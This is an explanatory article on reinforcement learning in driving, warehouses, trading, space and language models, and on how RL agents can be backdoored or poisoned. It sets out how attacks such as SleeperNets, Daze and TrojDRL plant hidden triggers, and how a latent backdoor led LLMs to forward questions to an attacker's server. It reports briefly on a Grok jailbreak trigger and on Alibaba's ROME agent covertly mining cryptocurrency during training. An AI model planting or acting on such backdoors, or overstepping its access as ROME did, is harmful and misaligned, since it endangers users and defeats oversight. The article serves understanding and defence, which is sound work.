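# Reinforcement learning in self-driving, warehouses, stock trading, space traffic and language models, and the risk of compromised agents

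## What a reinforcement learning agent is, and what it means to compromise one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical score for what follows. Over many repetitions, training makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. In supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, people supply the right answers in advance, for instance by labelling pictures, whereas an agent learns only from its score. The method became famous through games such as Go, and researchers have since tried it on cars, warehouse robots, share portfolios, satellites and chatbots.

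Reinforcement learning also has its own security problem, because a person who can alter an agent's observations or rewards during training can change how it behaves afterwards. The change sometimes stays hidden until that person triggers it.

### The training loop

An agent merging a car from a slip road onto a motorway, for example, starts with an observation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Kiran, Sobh and colleagues, 2020) lists what this usually includes: the car's own position, heading and speed, the obstacles within sensor range, the lane, the time to collision and the traffic signals. Some systems use raw camera or lidar data instead. The agent then picks an action, which may be a steering angle and a throttle setting or one of a few options (speed up, slow down, change lane). The traffic responds, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward, which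 is the score for that step. This repeats until the merge succeeds or fails.

The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, and it is now usually a neural network. After a batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that had good results more likely. The agent learns through this adjustment, which is called the policy update.

Early in training the car acts almost at random and crashes often, so developers start in a simulator. The simulator needs to be closed-loop, meaning that the other vehicles react to what the agent does. A recording of real traffic will not work because the drivers in it cannot react to the agent's car.

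Somebody also has to write the reward. In the merge task of highway-env, an open-source driving simulator documented by the Farama Foundation, the default reward settings are −1 for a collision, +0.2 for high speed and −0.05 for a lane change, and the agent makes one decision per second. The roles are reversed from the earlier example, so the agent is already on the motorway, other vehicles join from the ramp, and part of the reward is for making room for them. The ratio of −1 to +0.2 affects how much collision risk the agent will accept for a second of high speed, and a designer has to choose that ratio. Kiran and colleagues call the design of driving rewards "still very much an open question".

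The standard formal description of this setup is the Markov decision process, written (S, A, R, T, γ). S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of available actions. R gives the reward for each step. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and "Markov" means that earlier history adds nothing to that prediction. On a motorway, T includes the reactions of other drivers, which nobody can write down exactly, so the simulator approximates T. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

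The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The discount factor γ can change which action training favours. Suppose the merging car can either force its way into a narrow gap, earning +0.2 a second for three seconds and then −1 for a crash, or brake first, earning nothing for one second and then +0.2 a second for three seconds. With γ = 0.9, forcing the gap returns about −0.19 and braking about 0.49, so training favours braking. With γ = 0.5, forcing the gap returns 0.225 and braking 0.175, so training favours forcing the gap despite the crash.

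The value function V(s) is the return that a policy π can expect on average from state s onwards:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | s₀ = s], when the agent acts by π.

For the merging car, V is high when the car is beside a wide gap and low when it is at the end of the slip road with a lorry alongside. Many algorithms learn an estimate of V together with the policy, and make an action more probable when its result is better than the estimate.

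The car never has the full state, because a lorry can hide a motorcycle and the car's sensors are noisy. The car acts on observations, and an attacker can change an observation without changing anything on the road.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization, or PPO, a widely used training algorithm. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and running several rounds of optimisation on that batch, which raise the probability of actions that did better than expected. It limits each update by clipping, which removes any further gain once an action's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, such as 20 per cent, in the direction indicated by the batch. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, PPO scored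 0.82 with clipping at 20 per cent, compared with −0.39 when updates had no limit. Clipping guards against unstable updates but not against false data, because the algorithm uses the observations and rewards in the batch without checking them.

### Compromised, or just badly trained

A self-driving car can crash without anyone having attacked it. If an engineer set γ to 0.5 by mistake, the agent would force its way into narrow gaps, because that maximises the return in the example above. An agent that behaves badly because of an error like this is poorly trained. A simulator without lorries or a crash penalty that is too small could also produce a poorly trained agent.

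A compromised agent is one whose trained behaviour an outsider or an insider has deliberately altered. The general method is poisoning, which means deliberately altering the observations, rewards, data, simulator or starting model that an agent learns from. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, divide poisoning by its aim. In what they call policy replacement, the attacker interferes with rewards or actions until the agent learns a policy of the attacker's choosing, which it follows all the time. In a backdoor attack, the agent behaves normally until it meets a trigger, a pattern or event chosen by the attacker, and then takes the attacker's target action. In their simulated motorway test, the agent was supposed to move left to make room for a joining vehicle, and the target action was to merge right.

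The backdoor is harder to notice than the engineer's mistake with γ because the attacker designs it to be. In Rathbun and colleagues' formulation, the attacker wants the agent to take the target action reliably when the trigger is present, and wants the attack to be stealthy. Stealth means that, on the ordinary task, the poisoned policy's V(s) should differ as little as possible from that of a cleanly trained policy. A few thousand test merges would expose the mistake with γ, but they probably wouldn't reveal the backdoor unless the trigger appeared among them, because the attacker aims to leave the score on such tests unchanged.

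Accidental faults and backdoors also differ in how their risk can be estimated. If an accidental fault appears once in a million merges, an insurer can price it and a regulator can decide whether to tolerate it. A backdoor has no such rate, because an attacker decides when and where to present the trigger, and can present it to many cars on one evening. An investigator may be unable to tell from a single swerve which of the two caused it.

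Rathbun and colleagues also distinguish poisoning from "evasion attacks", which target an agent that has trained properly and is already at work. The attacker deceives the agent by making small, calculated changes to its observations. For the merging car, that might mean altering the camera feed so that an approaching van seems further off. Rathbun and colleagues list three drawbacks for the attacker. The changes take heavy computation while the agent is running, a change that works on one observation often fails on another, and many changes are so precise that the attacker needs direct access to the sensors. A backdoor trigger can be one fixed pattern. But the researchers making this comparison are presenting a backdoor attack, which has a large drawback of its own, because they assume that the attacker has already broken into the machine where the agent trains.

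### The claim of large-scale adoption

How much this matters depends on where such agents are used. In a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, Rathbun and colleagues describe "large scale adoption of RL methods in safety and security critical settings". The five settings they name are the fine-tuning of large language models, self-driving vehicles, warehouse robots, stock trading and space traffic. They warn that "poorly trained or otherwise compromised agents" can do significant damage to those around them. That phrase groups poor training with compromise, which the last few paragraphs treated separately. They cite one source for each of the five settings and one for the harm.

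Three grades of use help in judging those sources. A policy is fielded if it runs in a product or service in ordinary operation, piloted if it has had a limited real-world trial, and simulation only if all the evidence comes from simulators or past data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024), a survey of real-world successes, uses a similar but finer scale with six levels. Level 0 is validation in simulation alone, levels 1 and 2 are laboratory tests, level 3 is confined real operating conditions, level 4 is diverse real operating conditions, and level 5 is a commercial product. A laboratory test on real hardware is more than simulation and less than a pilot. On both scales, the grade applies to the learned policy, not the machine around it. For example, a robot taxi may carry passengers every day even though the reinforcement learning planner designed for it has been tested only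 in simulation.

Three of the five cited sources report only simulations. The warehouse source, *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues, 2022), is a collaboration between the logistics company Dematic and the University of Edinburgh. The researchers trained and tested their agents in two simulators, with layouts based on the warehouses of Dematic's customers. They aimed to beat hand-written rules, two of which they describe as established industry heuristics that Dematic uses. The paper is therefore better evidence that Dematic was using such rules than that reinforcement learning had replaced them.

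In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Trading Automation in The Stock Market*, Kabbani and Duman (2022) report that their trading agent achieved a Sharpe ratio, a measure of profit relative to risk, of 2.68 on data held out of training. That is a good test score, but results in a live market could differ.

Of the cited research, the space study is the furthest from adoption. In *Satellite Navigation and Coordination with Limited Information Sharing*, Dolan, Nayak and Balakrishnan (2022) simulated up to ten satellites and three pieces of debris in a square two kilometres on a side. They call the scenarios "unrealistically dense" and warn that the collision rates do not represent real operations. They also describe the work as "one of the first efforts" to use reinforcement learning with several agents for satellite navigation and collision avoidance, so it cannot document large-scale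 use.

The survey by Kiran and colleagues, cited for driving, is more mixed. It covers dozens of studies, many of them in simulators, and includes one pilot in which a full-sized car learned to follow a lane and completed a 250-metre stretch of road. Its conclusion mentions "a few successful commercial applications" without naming them, but still describes reinforcement learning for real-world driving as an emerging area.

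The citation for language models does support the claim. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 with reinforcement learning, using people's preferences between the model's outputs as the reward. Their training prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's service. This is the only one of the five sources that ties the training directly to a named product with users.

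Rathbun and colleagues support their claim about harm by citing *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022). The review opens with a long list of fields that have "widely adopted" reinforcement learning, and it warns of "unacceptable catastrophes" if developers neglect safety. Its examples are safety requirements, such as that a robot must not hurt the people it works with, rather than actual accidents. A few pages later, the review casts doubt on how widely reinforcement learning has been adopted, saying that most applications to date "are merely simulations" and that there is "still a long way to go" before real-world use.

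Whether the attack works does not depend on the introduction's claim about industry. That claim could still have been true in 2024, and could be true now, because the six sources first appeared between 2020 and 2022 and companies have little reason to publish how they trade or steer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* faced the same limit, since it could grade a system only by the experiments its developers had chosen to report. For four of the five settings, evidence of large-scale use has to come from sources other than those cited.

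### From a bad decision to an injured person

Even a deployed agent with a backdoor will not necessarily hurt anyone. Whether it could depends on four questions, and the answers differ a lot between an agent that drives a car and one that trades stocks.

1. Does reinforcement learning train the system in use?
2. Which decisions does the learned policy make?
3. What checks stand between a decision and its effect?
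4. Who is exposed if the decision is bad?

The answer to the first question depends on the policy's grade of use. A backdoor in a policy used only in simulation can spoil an experiment and waste money, but it cannot harm bystanders.

Robots that use reinforcement learning differ in how much the learned policy controls. In the system that Krnjaic and colleagues designed, the learned policies choose which shelf location each worker or vehicle should go to next, and a conventional path-finding program plans the route and individual moves. An attacker who controlled the policy could send vehicles to the wrong aisle all day, but would need something more to steer one into a person, because the policy doesn't control steering. In contrast, an attacker who controlled the merging car's policy could steer the car if that policy sets the steering angle directly.

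The third question is about runtime checks, separate systems that can block or replace an agent's action before it takes effect. Examples include an emergency brake with its own radar and a trading firm's limit on order size. A check is most useful when it shares nothing with the agent. If the brake uses the same camera feed and network as the policy, whatever misleads the policy may also mislead the brake. The check also has to cover the relevant action, since a brake that monitors the road ahead does little to stop a sudden swerve to the right.

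The answer to the last question determines what "harm" means in each setting. Passengers in the merging car and other drivers can die. A bad trade loses money, which may belong to other people. Two satellites may collide with nobody within hundreds of kilometres, but the debris endangers other spacecraft for years. With a language model, the person at risk is often the user, and increasingly anyone whose files or accounts the model can access.

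## Where an attacker can reach the training process

A developer who trains the merging car's policy will seldom write every part of the system. The simulator may come from a robotics group, the training library from volunteers, the starting network from a public website and the computing power from a cloud company. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) maps this supply chain for reinforcement learning and calls the earliest stage that an attacker has compromised the "point of infection". If a tampered library plants a backdoor during training, the point of infection is the earlier step of installing the library.

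| Entry point | What an attacker could alter | Access it takes | Who has that access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Behaviour already in the network before reinforcement learning begins | Publishing or editing a model that others build on | Model publishers, hosting sites, staff who prepare the model |
| Logged data | Recorded observations, actions and rewards | Permission to edit the dataset | Dataset publishers and hosts, data engineers |
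| Simulator | What the agent sees and what its actions lead to | Control of the simulator's code, or of another agent inside it | Simulator developers, suppliers of ready-trained agents, cloud providers |
| Reward signal | The score for each step | A foothold on the training machine | Training staff, cloud providers, intruders |
| Stored experience | Completed episodes waiting for the policy update | A foothold on the training machine, often including its memory | Training staff, cloud providers, intruders |
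| Training software | Whatever data the altered component handles | Getting altered code into a library that the developer installs | Library maintainers, or anyone with their credentials |
| Finished weights | The policy itself | Permission to replace or edit the file before use | Hosting sites, people who re-upload models, deployment staff |

### The starting model

Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, showed that clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor already in the starting network. Before the reinforcement learning stage, they mixed poisoned examples into the supervised training of two language models, Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The examples taught each model to forward a user's question to an attacker's server and use the reply in its answer. After the supervised training, the models did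 so on at most 0.2 per cent of prompts, which a developer could easily miss.

Lai and colleagues then ran ordinary reinforcement learning with unaltered data and reward. The attacker's server returned correct answers, so forwarding a question earned the model more reward than attempting it, and training reinforced forwarding. Qwen3-8B forwarded no questions for the first 144 training steps and nearly all of them by step 300. On questions unlike those in training, the forwarding rate reached about 20 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 13 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

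The attacker never touched the reinforcement learning stage, but the attack needed that stage to allow internet access. The initial backdoor also had to be strong enough. When Lai and colleagues started from a model trained on data with only 2 per cent poisoned examples, reinforcement learning failed to amplify the backdoor. Reinforcement learning amplifies planted behaviour only if it earns reward, as forwarding questions to a well-informed server does. Swerving into traffic doesn't earn reward, so the result may not carry over to a driving policy.

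### Logged data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent does not act during training. It learns from a fixed set of recorded steps, each with an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation. Developers use this method where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous. An attacker can tamper with the training just by editing the records.

In *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can change up to 5 per cent of a dataset and nothing else. The attacker first trains a separate model on the clean data and looks for the steps where that model's predictions are furthest off, because an agent learns most from those steps. The attacker then puts a trigger, a harmful action and a high reward into each of them. The trigger is one sensor reading set to a high but valid value that doesn't fit the readings around it.

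The tests used public datasets from three simulated walking and running robots. With one widely used offline algorithm, the poisoned agent for a two-legged walker scored 3,430 without the trigger, 452 when the trigger appeared every ten steps, and 3,166 when it appeared every twenty. The agent for a one-legged hopping robot scored 1,941, 33 and 1,377 in the same three conditions. So an attacker would have to present the trigger often to do much damage. The abstract describes "high attack success rates", but the experiments measure lost reward, which doesn't show how often the agent took the target action.

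The choice of records also limits who could carry out this attack. When Zhao and colleagues poisoned 5 per cent of the walker's records at random, the agent still scored 2,972 with the trigger every ten steps. A shared dataset's publisher or host can pick out the most influential records in the whole collection, as can anyone who breaks into their systems, but someone who contributes a few recordings can't. An attacker could try poisoning more records instead, but doubling the share to 10 per cent cut the hopping robot's ordinary score to 937, which a developer would probably notice.

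### The simulator

Many simulators, including the robotics simulators MuJoCo and PyBullet, only receive the agent's action and return the next observation. The developer training the agent calculates the reward in their own code. A dishonest simulator developer therefore can't see or change the rewards, which earlier backdoor attacks relied on doing.

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, found a way around this called Daze. Suppose the target action for the merging car is to accelerate. The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to what the car observes. If the car accelerates, the simulator shows the ordinary scene again and the car continues as if the trigger had never appeared. If the car does anything else, the simulator replaces its choices with random actions for several steps. Random driving goes badly, so the developer's own reward code gives those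 steps low scores. The car learns to accelerate at the trigger because doing so keeps its choices from being replaced.

The attack's one assumption about the task is that acting at random is never the best policy, which is true of almost any task worth training an agent to do. Under that assumption, Rathbun and colleagues prove that any optimal policy in the doctored simulator always takes the target action when the trigger appears and is also optimal at the original task. Training seldom reaches an optimum, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

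On three simulated robots, with the trigger in 1 per cent of steps, agents trained with PPO took an action close to the target in 92.4 to 98.5 per cent of triggered states. Their ordinary scores were at most 6 per cent below those of clean agents. The trigger in these tests was an extra number added to the observation, so an attacker could not physically show it to a real robot. Two further tasks used triggers that a depth camera could detect. Success rates were 92.3 per cent when a small wheeled robot had to cross an intersection without hitting another robot, and 93.2 per cent when a robot had to deliver a ball to a table.

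The results table lists these two tasks as "Real World Environments", but the success rates come from simulation. Rathbun and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on physical robots. With the trigger present, the wheeled robot sped into the intersection and crashed, and the other robot turned sharply left, crashed and dropped its ball. These demonstrations show that a backdoor can survive the move from simulator to hardware, though not how often. As far as the researchers know, nobody had shown this before.

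An attacker may not need to write the simulator, because developers often fill a simulated road or game with agents that somebody else has trained. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack hidden in one of these training partners, which can only observe and act as an ordinary partner would. Most of the time the partner plays normally, but occasionally it makes a set sequence of moves, the trigger. If the victim responds with the actions the attacker wants, the partner starts losing on purpose, which raises the victim's reward.

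Liu and colleagues tested this on the video games Pong, Surround and Boxing. With 3 per cent of the training experience poisoned, the victim carried out more than 90 per cent of the triggered actions, and its return fell by 80 per cent. The later conference version of *Fox in the Henhouse* describes the 90 per cent figure as a peak. For a self-driving car, the trigger would be another vehicle's manoeuvre, so the attacker wouldn't have to tamper with a camera or put up a sign.

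### Inside the training machine

The reward signal and stored experience are usually on the machine where the agent trains. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues classify attacks on that machine by when the attacker acts.

An inner-loop attack alters training steps as they happen. The attacker intercepts the merging car's observation before it reaches the car, adds the trigger, waits for the car's action and then changes the reward so that the target action is rewarded most. The attacker must decide whether to poison each step before knowing how the merge will end.

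In an outer-loop attack, the attacker waits until the car has finished merging and the record of the whole merge has been stored for the next policy update. The attacker then reads the record, adds the trigger to some of the steps and changes their rewards based on what happened afterwards. With 0.5 per cent of steps poisoned, this attack succeeded almost 100 per cent of the time on the simulated merge. TrojDRL, an earlier inner-loop attack, succeeded 57 per cent of the time with a reward setting twice as large.

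Both kinds assume that the attacker has already broken into the training machine and can see every observation, action and reward. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues argued that an outer-loop attack needs no more access than an inner-loop one, but their later paper on simulators says that outer-loop attacks often require malware with "RAM level access", which can read and rewrite the machine's working memory. Daze is also an inner-loop attack, but it comes with the simulator, so the attacker doesn't have to break in.

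Tampering with an agent's stored experience is hard for an outsider, who has to get past the company's defences, work out how unfamiliar and perhaps proprietary code stores that experience, and keep editing it throughout a training run without crashing the run or attracting attention. An engineer on the training team already has most of what is needed. So does a cloud provider whose machines run the job, although it may not know the customer's code.

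### Training software and finished weights

Vyas and colleagues designed two attacks that don't require a break-in. TrojanentRL hides in the rollout buffer, the library code that holds a batch of experience until the policy update. Developers rarely inspect such components, partly because small changes to them can spoil training. The altered buffer checks for a white pixel in the corner of the image and changes observations and rewards to plant the backdoor. Vyas and colleagues say this needs far less privilege than earlier attacks. That is a fair description of how the attacker gets in, but once the developer runs the buffer, it has much the same control over the data as an intruder would.

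InfrectroRL edits a network's weights after training. It picks one neuron in each layer, makes the first respond only to the trigger pixels, and strengthens the path from that neuron to the target action. It needs no training data and takes minutes on a graphics processor. An attacker could download a public model, edit it and upload it again under a similar name.

The researchers tested both attacks on six Atari video games. "Score kept" in the table is the poisoned agent's ordinary score as a share of a clean agent's.

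| Game | TrojanentRL: attack success | TrojanentRL: score kept | InfrectroRL: attack success | InfrectroRL: score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 97% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Breakout | 30% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Qbert | 31% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Space Invaders | 23% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Seaquest | 97% | 76% | 100% | 87% |
| Beam Rider | 100% | 91% | 100% | 94% |

In three of the games, TrojanentRL often failed to produce the target action, although the trigger still did harm, cutting the score in Space Invaders by 78 per cent. In Seaquest the poisoned agent lost a quarter of its ordinary score, so the attack was not very stealthy. Vyas and colleagues say that TrojanentRL defeats every defence based on retraining, but this is because they assume the defender retrains with the same doctored library, and retraining with a clean copy would defeat the attack.

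InfrectroRL is the stronger attack in these games, and its changes to the weights may be hard to notice. In three of the six games, they did not measurably reduce the agent's performance. Dave Banerjee, who works on AI integrity at the think tank IAPS, treats direct edits to a model's weights as a lower priority than poisoned data, because developers save snapshots during training and can spot a sudden loss of quality by comparing them. But his examples are crude, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, and someone who downloads a finished model has no earlier snapshots to compare it with. Banerjee also warns that a person with access to the deployment system could replace the approved model with one trained elsewhere, which would bypass every precaution taken with the training data.

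### Whether attackers could get this access

Much of the criticism of these threat models comes from researchers who publish attacks. Liu and colleagues object that an attacker who can read and write a victim's observations, rewards or policy already has "a degree of control that would obviate the need to attack". Vyas and colleagues call the usual requirements "highly impractical beyond academic settings", and the 2026 paper by Rathbun and colleagues describes earlier assumptions as "unrealistically invasive". Each of these papers presents an attack with weaker requirements, so the researchers have a reason to judge earlier work harshly.

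Still, the objection is right about an intruder who wants to steal or wreck what is on the training machine, since a backdoor is no use for that. It is weaker for an intruder who wants to affect the cars, because deploying the policy also puts the backdoor in vehicles that the intruder may have no other way to reach.

The other reply is that developers regularly use outside material, so an attacker can tamper with it and wait for them to install it. Liu and colleagues point to 2.6 billion downloads of pre-trained models from the hosting site Hugging Face, and to audits that found exploitable security flaws in more than 40 per cent of externally sourced models. Both figures are about machine learning in general, and an exploitable flaw need not be a planted backdoor. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar danger for AI systems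 that write code, where poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine.

Attackers have used this route against ordinary software. Vyas and colleagues cite torchtriton, a malicious package that got into test builds of the machine learning library PyTorch. The security company NSFOCUS reports in its *AI Security Incident Case* that in June 2026 a worm called Miasma poisoned 32 packages published under a Red Hat name. The attackers had hijacked publishing credentials, so the malicious versions carried signatures meant to show that they had not been tampered with. An attacker who can poison a cloud library in this way could presumably do the same to a rollout buffer.

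This reply applies more to some developers than to others. A student or a small start-up may download nearly everything in the table at the start of this section. A large company that records its own data, writes its own simulator and trains from scratch has far fewer outside suppliers, but it will probably still use open-source libraries, and its employees could still tamper with training.

An attacker who releases a doctored simulator to the public has to choose a trigger and a target action in advance, without knowing who will use the simulator or for what. This is difficult because an action such as accelerating is dangerous at an intersection but harmless on an empty road. The experiments mostly avoid this difficulty. In the Daze experiments, the researchers knew each task and chose target actions that would make the agent fail at it. The attack is much more plausible when the attacker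 knows the customer, for example as a contractor building a simulator for one car maker.

### Real cases

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of anyone deliberately poisoning a reinforcement learning agent outside research. The software attacks above did happen, but none is known to have planted a backdoor in a learned policy.

The closest thing to a backdoor in a widely used AI product seems to have been an accident. Banerjee recounts how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had used the social network X to post so many prompts for defeating safety limits that Grok 4, a language model trained on X posts, absorbed them. Typing "!Pliny" was then enough to remove the model's safeguards. Banerjee knows of no evidence that Pliny intended this, and it resulted from training on text rather than from rewards.

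Reinforcement learning has also failed in strange ways without any attacker. Lai and colleagues report that during training, ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. By the definitions used earlier, ROME was poorly trained rather than compromised.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Banerjee notes that victims of sabotage dislike publicity and that successful saboteurs have no reason to seek it. But most of the policies in the studies cited for large-scale adoption were never used outside simulation, which would give an attacker little to attack. Sabotage could also be hard to detect. Alibaba's monitoring of the training run missed what ROME was doing, and the company found out from firewall alerts in its cloud service. A backdoor that waits for its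 trigger would not set off such an alert during training.

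## How a hidden trigger is trained into an agent

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker alters a small number of observations and rewards, and the victim's own training algorithm, such as PPO, then trains the backdoor into the agent. For the merging car, the attacker has to make moving right seem rewarding whenever the trigger is in view, even though it may cause a crash, and leave the car's driving unchanged the rest of the time.

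### The attacker's two aims

In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues write these aims as two optimisation problems. Let s be an ordinary state, δ(s) the same state with the trigger added, a⁺ the target action, and π⁺ the poisoned policy.

Success: maximise E[π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s))]

Stealth: minimise E[|V⁺(s) − V(s)|]

The first expression is the probability, averaged over states, that the poisoned agent takes the target action when it sees the trigger. The average includes states where that action is disastrous. In the second, V⁺ is the value of the poisoned policy on the ordinary task with no trigger, and V is the value of a policy that the same algorithm learned from clean data. A policy will almost never exactly match a continuous target such as a steering angle, so Rathbun and colleagues, in their work on Daze, replace the probability with the distance between the agent's action and the target.

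*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), one of the first demonstrations of such an attack, defines the attacker's goal as reducing the agent's total reward as much as possible when the trigger is present. It also requires that the trigger barely affect an agent without the backdoor. Otherwise, an experimenter could mistake an ordinary weakness of neural networks, such as errors caused by a strange patch of pixels, for a planted backdoor.

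Ordinary testing cannot detect a backdoor that meets the stealth aim, because it only estimates V. Running more test merges makes the estimate more precise but does not help reveal the backdoor. In one of the *SleeperNets* tests, a simulated robot car senses its distance to obstacles called vases, and the trigger is a reading that shows four vases at once, in front, behind, left and right. The simulator contains only one vase, so a developer could run it indefinitely without encountering the trigger.

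In tests by Kiourti and colleagues on the video game Breakout, poisoned agents played about as well as a clean agent without the trigger but far worse with it. Without the trigger, the three poisoned agents lasted between 621 and 741 game states on average before losing a life, and the clean agent lasted 613. With the trigger constantly on screen, the poisoned agents lasted between 20 and 26 states and the clean agent lasted 723.

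However, the stealth aim covers only the agent's score, and some attacks leave very obvious traces in the training data.

### Paying a fixed bonus

In TrojDRL, the trigger is a three-by-three-pixel patch in the corner of the screen. At regular intervals during training, the attacker adds the patch to what the agent sees. The attacker then sets the reward to +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it does anything else.

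The attack needs the penalty as well as the bonus because training strengthens only actions that do better than expected. If every action earned +1 when the patch was visible, the agent would learn to expect that reward, and training would not favor any action over the others.

The agent also has to try the target action before training can reinforce it. A strong version of TrojDRL overrides the agent's choice, forcing the target action at half of the poisoned steps and some other action at the rest. A weak version changes only observations and rewards, so it depends on the agent trying the target action by chance. Kiourti and colleagues tested both versions on six Atari games. The attacks needed as few as 20,000 poisoned states out of 80 million in training, or 0.025 per cent, and the agents took the target action 99 to 100 per cent of the time when the trigger was present.

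In *BadRL*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2024) kept the fixed reward but chose the poisoned steps more carefully. Their attacker first practises on a simulator of the clean task to estimate how much return the agent would lose by taking the target action in each state, then poisons only the states where the loss is largest. The attacker also tunes the trigger's pixels so that learning the backdoor changes the network's weights in much the same direction as learning the game, which makes later clean training less likely to erase the backdoor.

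BadRL succeeded 100 per cent of the time on four Atari games with 0.002 to 0.003 per cent of training steps poisoned. In the same comparison, TrojDRL succeeded 99 per cent of the time on Pong but only 16 to 35 per cent on the other three games. After training, showing the trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of states cut the scores of agents poisoned by BadRL by at least three quarters. However, BadRL's attacker needs a working copy of the victim's task, which Rathbun and colleagues consider unlikely when the task is proprietary.

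### Why a fixed bonus can fail

Atari games may have made training a hidden trigger into an agent look easier than it is. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a merging car sees the trigger. The target action earns the attacker's reward of +1 and ends the episode, as a crash would. Any other action earns −1 but leads to a state worth 10, so its total value is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, compared with 1 for the target action.

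Target action: 1

Any other action: −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8

The car has far more to gain from carrying on than from the bonus, so it learns to ignore the trigger.

The attacker could raise the bonus and penalty from 1 to a larger number c. In this example any c above 4.5 would work, because c would then exceed −c + 9. But the attacker has to guess how much the agent stands to lose, and the same c has to work in every state.

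Rathbun and colleagues prove that in some tasks no value of c is large enough. In their counterexample, an agent that survives the first triggered state keeps meeting the trigger and collecting the bonus, so surviving becomes more valuable as c rises. If γ is 0.9 and every later step gives a reward of c, those future rewards are worth 10c. For any c, the target action is then worth c and the alternative 8c.

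A fixed bonus can also spoil the agent's normal behaviour. In the second counterexample, a fast route and a slow route lead to the same finish. The slow route gives the agent an extra chance to meet the trigger and collect a bonus, so training can favour it even though the fast route is better in the ordinary task. The proof holds only if γ is greater than 1 − β, where β is the share of steps that the attacker poisons. At a β of 0.5 per cent, γ would have to exceed 0.995, so this failure may be rare in practice. Still, TrojDRL badly damaged normal behaviour in the car-racing experiment below, where the poisoned agents kept only 26.6 per cent of a clean agent's return.

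### A reward that adapts

SleeperNets subtracts the value of whatever comes next. If the agent is in a triggered state and moves to state s′, the attacker sets the reward to:

1 − γV(s′) for the target action

0 − γV(s′) for any other action

The training algorithm scores an action by its reward plus γV(s′), so the two γV(s′) terms cancel. In the example above, the episode ends after the target action, so V(s′) is 0 and the action is worth 1. Any other action now earns −9 and leads to a state that contributes 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it is worth 0. What happens after a triggered state therefore no longer affects which action the agent learns to take there.

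The attacker makes a second adjustment so that the agent still learns its ordinary task. Suppose the same scene is worth 9 without the trigger but only 1 with it. The step leading to the scene would then look 0.9 × (9 − 1) = 7.2 worse than it should, and the agent might learn to avoid that step. To cancel the difference, the attacker adds 7.2 to the reward for that step.

The attacker does not know V exactly but can estimate it from a finished episode by adding up the discounted rewards the agent went on to collect. SleeperNets therefore edits stored episodes rather than intervening while the agent is acting. In the working version, the attacker can also multiply the bonus by c, as before, and choose how much of γV(s′) to subtract.

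Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about the altered task. The first is that a policy is optimal in triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there. This follows from the cancellation, which makes the value of a triggered state equal to the probability of the target action. The second is that a policy is optimal in the ordinary states of the altered task if and only if it is optimal in the original task. This holds because the second adjustment leaves the value of every policy in ordinary states unchanged.

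The proofs assume that a triggered observation never occurs in the ordinary task, that each one corresponds to exactly one ordinary observation, and that the attacker knows V and can set rewards of any size. Like the proofs for Daze, they apply to optimal policies, which a particular training run may not reach.

### Tests on driving, trading and games

Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets on six simulated tasks. They trained the agents with PPO, using three random seeds (separate training runs from different starting points) for each result. Highway Merge is the motorway task from earlier sections, and Safety Car is the one with the robot car and its vase sensors. In Trade BTC, the agent takes positions in Bitcoin using daily prices and volumes from the boom of 2020 to 2024. The target action is to short Bitcoin with all the agent's funds, which is a bet that the price will fall. The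 other three tasks are games.

They compared SleeperNets with the weak version of TrojDRL and with a version of BadRL with a hand-made trigger. To measure success, they recorded an ordinary episode, added the trigger to every observation and calculated how likely the agent was to choose the target action. "Normal return" in the table is the poisoned agent's ordinary score as a share of a clean agent's, capped at 100 per cent. The figures in brackets are standard deviations across seeds, in percentage points.

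| Task | Target action | Poisoning limit | SleeperNets success | TrojDRL success | BadRL success | SleeperNets normal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | Merge right | 0.5% | 100% (0) | 57.2% (29.0) | 0.2% (0.1) | 99.0% (0.4) |
| Safety Car | Accelerate | 0.5% | 100% (0) | 86.7% (3.3) | 70.6% (17.4) | 96.5% (25.4) |
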